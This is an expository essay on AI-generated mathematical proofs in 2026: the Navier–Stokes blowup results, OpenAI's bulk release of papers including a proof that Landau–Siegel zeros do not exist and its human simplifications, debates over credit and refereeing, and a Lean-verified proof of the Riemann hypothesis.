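Lean had not checked the text of OpenAI's 166-page manuscript. In October, Hansen's *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. The theorem stands, because Lean checked a complete proof of it, but a reader who gets stuck in the manuscript can't assume that Lean has checked the same step. Lei and Ren had started on a readable version in September, claiming no original contribution. Their companion paper on the pulses, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth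 Forcing, Part II* (2026), followed in November, as did a shorter re-proof, *A Simplified Proof of Finite-time Blowup of Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing* (2026). The checked theorem was available on the first day, but it took about 11 weeks to get a proof that people could comfortably read.

### The argument over the external force

On the day of the announcement, Luis Silvestre of the University of Chicago told Scientific American that mathematicians were all still discussing the implications. By 21 September, according to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, he had concluded that OpenAI had answered the prize question but that "the most important problem is unsolved". Most specialists wanted to find a blowup that the fluid produces by itself, and thought that using a force designed to cause one missed the point. Córdoba disagreed. He said that all known fluids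 are under some kind of external force, so including one "makes complete sense".

Córdoba is right that real fluids always have forces acting on them, but the usual ones would not help OpenAI's vortex. Gravity pulls equally on every part of a small body of water, and if the density is constant, a change in pressure can balance it exactly. This is why water in a glass stays still. OpenAI's force has to vary from point to point in step with the vortex, on scales that shrink to zero. *Cascade mechanisms for Navier-Stokes blow-up* (2026) notes that the force also creates the pulses.

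Silvestre's view had support from the theorem that Constantin and colleagues posted on 17 September, nine days after the announcement. It concerns forces that are real analytic, which means that the force's values in any small region determine it everywhere. Polynomials, sines and exponentials are analytic, and so is a force of zero. The flat function above is not, because it is 0 for every negative x and positive for every positive x. Their argument has three steps:

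- If the force is analytic in space, the flow is analytic too at every moment before the blowup.
- OpenAI's flow is perfectly symmetric around its axis inside a small core. An analytic flow with such a core must be symmetric everywhere.
- A flow that is symmetric everywhere and grows at the rates of OpenAI's vortex cannot blow up.

This conclusion does not apply to OpenAI's flow because the pulses outside its core break the symmetry. They can do so because the force is non-analytic. The construction therefore would not work without the force, or with a simpler analytic one.

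Howlett reported that OpenAI's method could never solve the full problem without some completely new idea, but the theorem covers only flows that have both the symmetric core and those particular growth rates. Constantin and colleagues said they had not checked OpenAI's proof and had only worked out what followed from its statements.

The day after Howlett's article, Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians thought they were learning little from the solution. Tao had warned of this just before OpenAI's announcement. He regarded solving such problems as a "proxy goal" for understanding, and wrote that without understanding, even the Navier–Stokes problem matters much less to mathematics than popular accounts suggest.

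The "so far" in Brumfiel's title was fair, because other people soon began to use the result. *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup* (2026) takes any smooth flow, stills the fluid in a tiny region and puts a shrunken copy of OpenAI's vortex there. It concludes that an arbitrarily small change to any smooth force can produce a blowup, if we measure the change in a weak enough way. With stricter measures this is false. The November re-proof showed that the force can also be as weak as we like at every point if the fluid is already moving at the start. So the force has to be extremely precise, but it doesn't have to be strong. *A gentle introduction to the vortex layer cascade method* (2026) applies the layered approach to a simpler model equation, where it is easier to learn. This work is useful within one specialty but hasn't yet solved a problem outside it.

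### The blowup without a force

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no external force. Tao (2026) writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the paths specialists had expected to work, computing an approximate blowup and then proving that an exact one lies close to it. They did not try to remove the force from OpenAI's vortex.

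The approximate flow is discretely self-similar, meaning it repeats its pattern at smaller and smaller sizes. If each repetition halves the size, the speed doubles and the next repetition takes a quarter of the time, as in the rough calculation for a shrinking vortex. The flow can change shape between repetitions. This matters because in 1996 Jindřich Nečas, Michael Růžička and Vladimír Šverák ruled out blowups that keep exactly the same shape at every moment, provided that the flow fades suitably with distance. The flow shrinks by the same factor in every direction instead of becoming ever more elongated like OpenAI's vortex, so the theorem of Constantin and colleagues doesn't rule it out.

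A computed flow satisfies the equations only approximately, and rounding adds further error. But an approximate solution can be enough to prove that an exact one exists. For example, 1.4² is less than 2 and 1.5² is more than 2, so an exact square root of 2 must lie between 1.4 and 1.5. For a fluid, the proof has to show that the error is small enough and that correcting it does not create larger errors. Buckmaster had described this kind of proof in a July talk, and a Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), reposted the abstract in September. To account for rounding, the computer uses interval arithmetic, which stores a range certain to contain each number instead of a single rounded value.

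This result disproves option A and answers Silvestre's objection. It surprised specialists less than it would have earlier. Córdoba recalled that ten years ago "nobody believed" in a Navier–Stokes blowup, but by September Tao was describing a blowup without a force as widely expected. The proof mattered mainly because someone had finally made the expected method work.

People are still absorbing the paper. Tao called it technically readable and its strategy broadly clear, but said it needed more work to become a proper, professionally written proof. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the paper is 79 pages long and that the key numerical calculation behind it was not yet public a day after its release. On the same day, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a proof that the Euler equations blow up without a force, which Tao considered the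 better digested of the two.

Neither kind of blowup settles what the equations predict afterwards. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026) distinguishes the case where singularities form but the later flow is still uniquely determined from the case where several flows could follow. The Russian mathematician Olga Ladyzhenskaya thought the question of uniqueness deserved more emphasis. Uniqueness is arguably closer to what a physicist wants from an equation of motion, which is meant to predict what comes next.

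### Why a real fluid never gets there

No real fluid can reach infinite speed, so at some point before the blowup the equations must stop describing it. We can estimate that point for water. Take a vortex 1 mm wide that spins at 1 m/s, and let its speed double each time its width halves:

| Width of vortex | Speed | What happens in real water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1 m/s | The equations describe it very well |
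| 0.07 mm | 14 m/s | The pressure can drop by a whole atmosphere, so bubbles may form |
| 2 micrometres | 440 m/s | The speed is 30% of the speed of sound, and the changing density starts to matter |
| 0.7 micrometres | 1,480 m/s | The flow reaches the speed of sound |
| 0.3 nanometres | 3,300 km/s | The vortex is as narrow as the gap between neighbouring molecules |

Changes in pressure travel through a real fluid at the speed of sound, whereas under the equation ∇·u = 0 they take effect everywhere instantly. This approximation works well for slow flows, but when a fluid moves about as fast as sound, it piles up and its density changes. The vortex in the table is still more than 2,000 molecules wide when it reaches that speed. OpenAI wrote that after a breakdown one would have to track every particle individually, but engineers would switch to equations with a variable density long before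 that. The last row is fictional, since its speed of 3,300 km/s is about 1% of the speed of light.

Ordinary turbulence stays far from these extremes. In water stirred with one watt of power per kilogram, viscosity smooths out eddies smaller than about 0.03 mm, or some 100,000 molecules across. A vortex approaching a blowup would have to keep shrinking far below that size. Mathematicians also believe that any blowup in a fluid without walls is unstable, meaning that it needs extremely precise conditions (Google DeepMind, 2025). If they are right, the random motion of the molecules alone would be enough to disrupt it. Either of the 2026 blowups is therefore unlikely to be seen in a laboratory.

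### What engineers think

Ten days after OpenAI's announcement, Kovac, in *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, asked several experts in fluid dynamics what would change. "Not much," said Justin Beroz, who runs ReynKo, an engineering company that specialises in turbulence. Florian Schaefer of New York University explained that engineers already treat the equations as an approximation, good enough within certain limits. A failure of the equations outside those limits does not affect an aircraft or a weather forecast inside them. The experts were discussing the blowup with a force, but the blowup without one gives no more reason to worry, because the limits in the table are the same for both.

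The experts did see some possible indirect gains. Spencer Bryngelson of Georgia Tech thought that a proof of breakdown could have many useful knock-on effects, though it is sometimes unclear how they would come about. Schaefer hoped it would help people understand where the equations are incomplete. Beroz pointed to computer simulation. A new airplane can take ten years and $30 billion to develop, and he estimated that about half of that time and money is spent building and testing physical prototypes because the software is so poor.

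But the software is poor in large part because it uses approximate formulas for small eddies, not because of blowups. Engineers use these formulas because a simulation that follows every eddy needs roughly Re^(9/4) grid points, where Re is the Reynolds number. For a Reynolds number of 10 million, which is low for an airliner's wing, that is about 6 × 10¹⁵ points at every moment. A theorem that one special flow reaches infinite speed does not reduce the number of points or improve the formulas.

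The blowups could be of more modest help to people who study turbulence. Turbulent flows contain brief, intense bursts that standard theories do not predict well, and researchers could now compare these bursts with exact examples of a flow that concentrates without limit. They would still have to show that ordinary turbulence contains anything similar, which is far from certain if the blowups are unstable.

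Simulation may gain more from the method of the November proof than from the theorem. Engineers usually check a simulated flow against a finer simulation or a wind tunnel test. Alpöge and Buckmaster's approach gives a guaranteed limit on how far a computed flow can be from an exact one. A designer with such a guarantee for the drag on a wing could skip some of the tests that Beroz complained about. So far, mathematicians have obtained these guarantees only for a few carefully chosen flows, and turbulent air around a wing is much harder. Even a perfect solution of the equations would not give the right drag if the wing's surface or the incoming air differed from what the designer assumed.

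## OpenAI's release of 377 results: reading, shortening and absorbing proofs

Mathematicians needed about 11 weeks to produce a version of OpenAI's first Navier–Stokes proof that was comfortable to read. They were four weeks into that work when, on the evening of 6 October 2026, the company released 722 more papers. One of them, nine pages long, proved that a certain kind of zero does not exist. Number theorists analyzed it so quickly that within a month an undergraduate had a three-page version. Few of the other papers are likely to get that much attention.

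### What OpenAI released

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* had presented ten results on long-standing problems. The October release covered 372 problems according to counts made that week, or 377 according to others, with about two papers for each. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, went through it in the first four days:

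| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Problems OpenAI gave the model | about 4,000 |
| Problems with a result in the release | 372 |
| Full solutions | 63% of the 372 |
| Solutions of special cases only | 27% |
| Results with a complete Lean proof | 42% |
| Counterexamples | 21% |
| Withdrawals by 10 October | 3 |
| Other proofs that had needed repairs by then | 14 |

The Lean proofs covered about 156 problems. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even these results needed some expert attention. For the other 216 or so, somebody had to read the whole argument. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs are few for a collection of this size, but they include only what people had found in four days.

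OpenAI said that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Leech and colleagues estimated very roughly that the computing for each result cost $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, attempting all 4,000 problems would have cost between $0.4 million and $4 million. The Navier–Stokes proof alone had cost several million dollars.

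OpenAI put the papers in an online repository with rules for revising and citing them. According to its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company took advice from an independent group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and promised better citations and explanations in future releases. It released the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. Outsiders also couldn't run the model, which drew objections reported in TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*.

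The physicist Matt Strassler, in a post collected by Planet Musings (2026), found most of the papers "long, technical and extremely difficult to read". He thought they might well be correct, but that there were too few experts to check them all and rewrite them in a useful form. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) quoted Scientific American, which expected mathematicians to need months to learn which proofs contained important new ideas and which mostly recombined known techniques.

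Leech and colleagues began that sorting by assessing prominent results for significance, originality, formal checking, follow-up work and practical use. They placed at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, the best-known prize for mathematicians under 40. One of these is about whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation of the same general kind as y² = x³ − 2 has a solution in fractions. (This equation does, with x = 3 and y = 5.) Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole-number solutions. OpenAI's paper on fractions is 62 pages long and relies on two other papers from the same release, so a reader has to check all three to be sure of the result.

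### What a Landau–Siegel zero would be

The nine-page paper is about how evenly primes are spread among remainders. Every prime except 2 leaves remainder 1 or 3 when divided by 4, and in the long run the two groups are equally common. To make similar comparisons for another divisor q, number theorists use a real character, a rule χ that labels every whole number +1, −1 or 0. For q = 163, the label of n is 0 if 163 divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if some square leaves the same remainder as n when divided by 163, and −1 if no square does.

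In the long run, half of the primes get each label, but the split among the smallest primes can be very uneven. For q = 163, all 12 primes below 41 get −1. The first prime labelled +1 is 41, because 81² = 6,561 = 40 × 163 + 41.

Every character has an L-function, which combines all its labels:

L(s,χ) = χ(1)/1ˢ + χ(2)/2ˢ + χ(3)/3ˢ + …

We can also write it as a product with one factor, 1/(1 − χ(p)/pˢ), for each prime p. At s = 1, the prime 2 contributes a factor of 2 if its label is +1 and 2/3 if its label is −1. A long run of −1 labels therefore makes the product small, and for q = 163 it is about 0.246.

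A Landau–Siegel zero would be a real number β just below 1 at which L(β,χ) = 0, where "just below" means that (1 − β) log q is smaller than some fixed positive constant. Such a zero would require the label −1 to dominate among primes up to a large power of q, so half of the possible remainders would occur for hardly any primes in that range.

Few people expected to find a Landau-Siegel zero. In February, *Numerical Computations Concerning Landau-Siegel Zeros* (Lu, Zaman and Zhao, 2026) reported a computer search through every q up to 10 billion that found no zero within 1/(5 log q) of 1. But a search can't cover every q, and without a proof number theorists had to allow for such zeros in many of their arguments.

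Carl Ludwig Siegel had shown in 1935 that these zeros could not be extremely close to 1, but his proof contained a constant that nobody could calculate. Some theorems therefore held only "for large enough numbers", with no way of telling how large. This affected results about the class number of a number system, which measures how badly factorization into primes fails to be unique and equals 1 if every number factors in only one way. For the system we get by adding √d to the fractions, with d negative, the best lower limit anyone could calculate grew only like log |d|. *Consequences of "No Siegel zeros"* (Granville, 2026) gives a lower limit on L(1,χ) that makes the class number grow at least like √|d|/log |d|. If |d| is 10²⁰, then ignoring constant factors, the old limit is 46 and the new one is over 200 million.

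The proof also showed that a group of conditional theorems rest on a false assumption. Some number theorists had worked out what would follow if Landau–Siegel zeros existed, and the consequences were surprisingly good. Roger Heath-Brown showed that there would be infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes, such as 17 and 19, that differ by 2. *The Hardy–Littlewood–Chowla conjecture in the presence of a Siegel zero* (2022) combined his theorem with a related one and strengthened both. "It's all moot now," Granville told Quanta Magazine. The theorems are still correct, but they give no information about twin primes, which rules out one possible route to proving the twin prime conjecture.

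### How the proof works

Each real character comes with a whole number d. For an odd prime p that does not divide d, the label χ(p) tells us whether d leaves the same remainder as a square when we divide by p. For q = 163, d is −163. OpenAI's argument, as Banks (2026) explained it in *On the OpenAI proof that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist*, has four main steps:

- Suppose that a zero lies extremely close to 1. Then most primes up to a large power of q have the label −1, if we give each prime p the weight (log p)/p.
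- For an odd prime p with the label −1, raising u + v√d to the power p has almost the same effect as changing the sign of √d. The two answers differ by a multiple of p. With d = 2 and p = 3, for example, (1 + √2)³ = 7 + 5√2, which differs from 1 − √2 by 6 + 6√2.
- Combine powers of many such numbers into one large determinant, and from it calculate a whole number that is not zero. The matches in the previous step make this number divisible by high powers of all the primes with the label −1.
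- A nonzero whole number cannot be smaller than a number that divides it. If 8, 9 and 25 all divide it, for instance, it must be at least 1,800. The number from the determinant is too small to have all the factors it is supposed to have, so there is no such zero.

On a logarithmic scale, the divisibility would require the determinant to be at least 16 units, but its size is at most about 13, ignoring smaller terms, so the contradiction holds by a fair margin. Banks noted that mathematicians had long used this kind of determinant in another part of number theory, the study of transcendental numbers such as π. The proof needs only one fact about L-functions, a classical inequality.

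### From nine pages to three

OpenAI's paper, dated 1 October, was terse. Its proof was by contradiction, along a sequence of characters, and gave no value for the constant. On 11 October Banks finished a 19-page version with every step written out, which was easier for most readers. He showed that (1 − β) log q is at least 0.003 for every q, using the search by Lu and colleagues for smaller q. Claude had helped him produce a report on the paper and an expanded draft, which he then revised line by line, rewriting proofs and changing the notation.

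Banks shared a draft with Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales in Canberra, who then removed the determinant, the hardest part to picture. Kerr (2026), in *A simpler proof that there are no Landau–Siegel zeros*, used the pigeonhole principle instead. If there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole. Here the pigeons are polynomials, and the holes are the possible lists of remainders when we evaluate a polynomial at a fixed set of points and divide each value by a certain product of primes. There are more polynomials than lists, so two polynomials share a list, and the product divides their difference at every point. The values of that difference are too small to be divisible by the product unless they are all zero. But David Masser proved in 1981 that a nonzero polynomial of such low degree cannot be zero at so many points of this kind. The paper is about six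 pages long, partly because Kerr could cite Masser's theorem. He credits ChatGPT with help on the mathematics and the writing.

Ben Green of the University of Oxford developed another version in conversation with OpenAI's model Astra, and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". On 19 October Terence Tao published a sketch of the proof on his blog and called Green's version "particularly elegant". Tao presented the argument as a case of the polynomial method, in which we learn about a set of points from the polynomials that are zero on it. Larry Guth and Nets Katz had used the same method for Erdős's distinct distances problem, so people who worked on such problems could now approach the proof through a method they knew.

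Green's version also made the theorem's meaning for primes clearer. Guo (2026), in *An explicit elementary proof of no Landau–Siegel zeros*, explains that Green directly limited the weight of the primes with the label −1. Up to a large power of q, these primes can have only slightly more than half of the total weight, while a Landau–Siegel zero would require nearly all of it. Kevin Barreto, the Cambridge undergraduate who had worked on the Erdős problems with Liam Price, is credited with a sharper limit. Apart from smaller terms, the weight of these primes up to x is at most ½ log x + ¼ log q, out of a total of log x. For x = q¹⁰, that limit is 52.5% of the total.

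Barreto produced the three-page proof by adapting Green's version with both Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Quanta Magazine reported it on 5 November, 30 days after the release. He said he had been trying to use more elementary tools and that this made the proof shorter. Using elementary tools is a better aim than a low page count, because an author can always shorten a proof by citing a harder theorem or leaving out steps. Guo's version uses no complex numbers and improves Banks's constant from 0.003 to 0.01.

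None of this made the theorem stronger than what OpenAI had already released. As Guo pointed out, the quasi-Riemann proof in the same collection rules out these zeros and many others. The shorter proofs are valuable because people can learn the method from them, and by November people had started to use it. Granville wrote his version while preparing to teach analytic number theory the next semester. It includes a new proof of Linnik's theorem, which limits how far we have to look for a prime with a given remainder. The proof shows that for every large number Q, and every remainder that shares no factor with Q, some prime below Q¹³⁸ leaves that remainder when divided by Q. Number theorists had already proved this with Q⁵, but by much harder arguments that few courses have time for. *Landau-Siegel zeros over a base field and effective Brauer-Siegel* (2026), from October, extends the result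 about zeros from ordinary fractions to other number fields.

Hillel Furstenberg published his new proof of Szemerédi's theorem two years after the original, and experts took about three years to write out Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. A month is fast by comparison, but this paper was short, used mostly familiar tools, and answered a question number theorists cared about. Granville said he found this proof more emotional in some ways than the quasi-Riemann one, "because it's what I really tried to do."

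### More proofs than people can read

By the end of November, at least ten mathematicians had written about this one paper. Giving each of the 372 problems ten such readers would take 3,720 careful readings, most of them in narrow specialties with few experts.

The shortage of readers was already visible in August. In 1947 Heinz Hopf asked which even-dimensional spheres we can cover with consistent complex-number coordinates, as we can the ordinary sphere. By 1951 mathematicians had ruled this out for every dimension above two except six. On 23 August Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced, in a paper of nearly 100 pages written with Claude, that the six-dimensional sphere does have such coordinates. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University told Kakaes, in *Transformation*, that the paper was "so poorly written that it will take a while to check", and Alpöge agreed. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI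 formally proved a version of the statement, which gave people confidence in the result. But Abouzaid said in September that the work of digesting Alpöge's proof and connecting it with the formal one had only just begun.

Tao had warned of this surplus in his July lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, he said that mathematicians had never needed to be precise about their goals because the goals went together. Solving a hard problem helped the solver understand the subject and brought together others working on it. An AI can produce the solution without either benefit. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Tao compared the present to the early twentieth century, when paradoxes in the foundations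 of mathematics forced people to re-examine basic assumptions. Mathematics came out of that crisis stronger, and he thinks it could do so again.

Timothy Gowers is more worried. He fears the literature could expand enormously without any group of people sharing an understanding of any part of it. Most of mathematics would then resemble old subjects whose papers nobody reads any more. William Thurston's theorems about foliations drove people out of one small field, and Gowers is describing something similar across all of mathematics. The release makes his fear more plausible because the model worked on so many areas at once.

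Tens of thousands of such papers a month seem unlikely to bring the mathematical sciences to a halt, although Strassler predicted they would. Mathematicians can ignore papers they have no use for, and a language model can search an unread collection for a result they need, as ChatGPT did when it found forgotten solutions to Erdős's problems. Journals and hiring committees have less choice, because they have to judge whatever people send them.

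### Hiring, publishing and credit

An anonymous tenure-track mathematician, also in the Planet Musings collection, wrote in October that they had solved so many open problems with GPT Pro in the previous month that under the usual incentives they should write ten papers that semester, "which is clearly wrong". Somebody would also have to referee those papers. The mathematician proposed abolishing journals and giving people credit for explaining AI proofs to one another at workshops, where a committee can see whether the speaker understands the argument.

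Later that month 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard for two days and produced a report, *Math Research in the Age of AI*. They suggested, for example, that departments could let candidates for jobs and promotions leave future plans out of their research statements, since methods were changing so quickly. This small change is sensible because a model may solve a candidate's planned problems before the job begins. The organizers urged departments to adopt what they could immediately and to start longer discussions about how they judge research. They warned that this would mean more work for faculty, at least for a while, but thought it necessary to support students and young colleagues.

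In October, Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences published a broader report on the opportunities and risks of AI for pure and applied mathematics, with measures to reduce the risks. The most widely supported text on credit is the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union backs and more than 3,000 mathematicians have signed. Its signatories call for researchers to be open about their use of AI, for authors' rights to be protected, and for people to remain responsible for mathematical results.

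The Landau–Siegel papers already follow much of this. Banks, Kerr and Granville each said what AI had done, and Banks and Granville took full responsibility for the mathematics. Readers can learn from such statements who is vouching for a proof, but a committee can't learn from them how much credit to give. If a young mathematician had published Green's version with the same disclaimer of originality, a committee would have had to decide how much credit to give for guiding the model, recognizing an elegant proof and making it public. Strassler pointed out that scientists have traditionally earned much credit for simplifying other people's results. Richard Feynman is better known today than Julian Schwinger partly because everyone could learn Feynman's methods for calculations both men had done. That tradition is harder to apply when a model does much of the simplifying.

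### What work is left for people?

Some mathematicians expect more change than these reforms allow for. At the July congress Jacob Tsimerman, who had just received a Fields Medal, said he felt "quite confident" that AI would very shortly become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". He was about to join OpenAI's safety team, so he was not a neutral observer, but he was also warning students about the future of his own profession. Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who also received the medal there, disagreed. He expected people to supply new theories and ideas while AI filled in technical details, and he thought mathematicians would keep redefining which details counted as technical.

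Tao imagines a similar division of labour in "big mathematics", in which large groups of people and machines split up a project and people keep the creative parts (IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Willison, 2026). In July he added that the mathematical community would have to decide which results matter and what research should aim for.

People made some of those choices in October. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems that others had already posed, so the results don't show that the model can choose good questions. But people already use AI to rank problems. To judge how important the solved problems were, Leech and colleagues used an AI-generated list of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics and found 90 of them in the release. Nobody has shown that the ranking is reliable, but it was available within days, long before a committee of experts could have produced one.

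Explanation is even harder to describe as purely human work. Kerr told Quanta Magazine that he generally doesn't read AI papers directly. He asks a model for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and goes back with more questions when he gets stuck. The anonymous tenure-track mathematician had used GPT this way for more than a year and thought it did a "phenomenal job" of explaining proofs step by step. Astra also contributed to the version that Tao found elegant, though in July he had still counted explanation among the stages that take sustained human effort.

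Current models seem much better at adapting an explanation to one person's questions than at writing a paper for readers they can't talk to, so the often terrible style of the October papers doesn't show that they are bad at explaining. In the Landau–Siegel case, people still picked one paper out of 722, asked for a simpler argument, decided which tools counted as elementary, and checked the result. It is uncertain how long people will keep doing this work. Several mathematicians at the congress expected AI to struggle with inventing new theories. Tsimerman replied that people had earlier said it would never do mathematics at all, and then that it would never do research. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thought the evidence so far was consistent both with a limit on AI's originality and with no limit.

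Even if judging importance remains human work, mathematicians have usually learned to do it by trying to solve problems. Granville could tell at once how important the Landau–Siegel proof was because he had spent decades looking for one. Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, had a similar reaction to the August results, one of which concerned a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student. He wrote that he felt the importance of such problems "in my bones". Supervisors usually start students on open problems that are not too hard, which AI is now very good at solving.

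Daniel Litt suggested another way to learn. He imagined a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides to explain them, and thought that mathematicians would rush in, ask questions and work until they understood the answers. Kerr already reads AI proofs much like this, but he had done years of ordinary research before he began. No one has yet trained a mathematician entirely in such a library, so we don't know whether a student who could always ask for the answer would learn to choose worthwhile questions.

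## The Riemann hypothesis: a checked proof that nobody has read

The proof about Landau–Siegel zeros was nine pages long, so number theorists could rewrite it within weeks. On 20 November 2026, six weeks after OpenAI released that paper, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was too long for anyone to read. By the next day several programs had confirmed that the proof was correct, but nobody could explain why the hypothesis was true.

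### Zeros and primes

The zeta function is the simplest L-function, with the label +1 for every whole number:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Leonhard Euler showed that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/pˢ), for each prime p. At s = 2 the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645, and the factors for 2, 3, 5 and 7 already multiply to about 1.595.

Riemann let s be a complex number σ + it, with real part σ. The sum converges only if σ is above 1, but the function has exactly one analytic extension to every other s except 1. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. All its other zeros have real parts between 0 and 1 and come in mirror pairs, with a zero at σ + it paired with one at 1 − σ + it. The Riemann hypothesis is that σ is ½ for all of them, which would make each zero its own partner. The first one above the real axis is at about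 ½ + 14.13i.

Near a large number t, about one number in log t is prime. The standard estimate for the number of primes below x is therefore li(x), the integral of 1/log t up to x. In Riemann's formula for the error, every zero contributes a wave. The wave from the zero at ½ + 14.13i completes a cycle each time x grows by about 56%. The height of the wave from a zero with real part σ grows roughly like x^σ, so a single zero far to the right would eventually dominate the error.

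In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld proved that, if the hypothesis is true, the error is less than √x log x/(8π) for every x from 2,657 upwards. Here are the numbers for x = 10²⁴:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Primes below x | 18,435,599,767,349,200,867,866 |
| Estimate li(x) | 18,435,599,767,366,347,775,144 |
| Actual error | 17,146,907,278 |
| Schoenfeld's limit | about 2,200,000,000,000 |

The estimate has the first 12 digits right, and the error is about 128 times smaller than the limit. A zero with real part ¾ would add a wave that grows like x^(3/4), which is 10¹⁸ at this point, instead of x^(1/2), which is 10¹².

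This table could be trusted before the November proof. Jens Franke and colleagues first calculated the count in 2010 assuming the hypothesis, and David Platt confirmed it two years later without that assumption. In 2021 Platt and Tim Trudgian reported that the first 12 trillion or so zeros all lie on the line. That is enough to guarantee Schoenfeld's limit up to about 10²⁶, and the November proof extends the guarantee to every larger number.

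### October: no zeros beyond 7/8

Before October 2026, number theorists couldn't rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1, though they knew that such zeros would have to be extremely far from the real axis. OpenAI's October release included a paper with a proof of a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The proof covers the zeta function and all Dirichlet L-functions, the similar functions that number theorists use to study primes that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number.

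This is a much weaker limit. At x = 10²⁴, x^(7/8) is 10²¹, so if we ignore constants, the theorem allows an error of about 5% in the number of primes below x. The full hypothesis allows roughly a billionth of that error. The percentage the theorem allows falls as x grows, and at x = 10⁸⁰ it is about two millionths of 1%.

Even so, Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University thought that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). He was thinking of theorems that need the error to be smaller than x by a factor of some fixed power of x. Replacing ½ with 7/8 usually gives the same theorem with worse numbers.

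Number theorists could follow the proof because it combined things they already knew. It builds an average from a cubic theta series, a sum of waves related to cubes, and uses two finite sums of character values to look for zeros. A zero too far to the right would make both sums unusually large, and the proof limits how often this can happen. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) explains how a first version of the argument reaches 11/12 and a modified average lowers this to 7/8, then improves the figure further. *Dunn’s Research Contributes to OpenAI’s Proof of the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis*, from Georgia Tech, reports that OpenAI's model drew on techniques of the university's Alexander Dunn. Dunn and Radziwiłł had used such techniques to prove an old conjecture about cubic Gauss sums, assuming a generalized Riemann hypothesis.

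Jared Lichtman called the October proof the most significant achievement of AI in mathematics so far, "by quite a margin". Several people then worked on lowering 7/8, and *Amplified moments and a refinement of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is part of that work. Alpöge's release on 20 November made all their figures obsolete, but not necessarily their methods. At first, number theorists learned more from the weaker theorem because they could read its proof.

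### What the checkers checked

Alpöge released a four-page note and 175,187 files of uncommented Lean code. The final theorems cover the Riemann hypothesis and the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. He chose not to publish a prose version, drafted with Claude, that ran to more than 250,000 pages.

Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had published four criteria for trusting a proof in Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), from 21 November, explains how the proof met each of them:

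- The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians mean. Alpöge used the definition in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had already vetted.
- The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
- The code has to prove that statement and not a lookalike. Two independent tools compared the proved theorem with Mathlib's definition and found them identical.
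- The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel, the small program that applies the rules of logic, accepted it, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

The definition is one line long. For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2, −4, −6 and so on, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is ½. The definition excludes 1 because Lean assigns a value to ζ(1), just as it does to division by zero. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, recounts that an early version lacked this exception. If Lean's value at 1 had happened to be zero, the formal hypothesis would have been false merely because of that convention. Two mathematicians worked out that the value is about −0.98.

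Another way to test the statement is to derive a consequence that doesn't involve zeros. Guy Robin proved in 1984 that the Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when the divisors of every whole number n above 5,040 add up to less than e^γ n log log n, where e^γ is about 1.781. The divisors of 5,040 itself add up to 19,344, just over the limit of about 19,237. Maier reports that volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with an existing formal proof of the equivalence and obtained Robin's inequality, which they also checked.

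Andrew Sutherland published the results of his own checks on the day of the release. The exported proof is 62 gigabytes. According to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), one independent checker, nanoda, accepted it in 28 minutes and another, con-leche, in just over three minutes. The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

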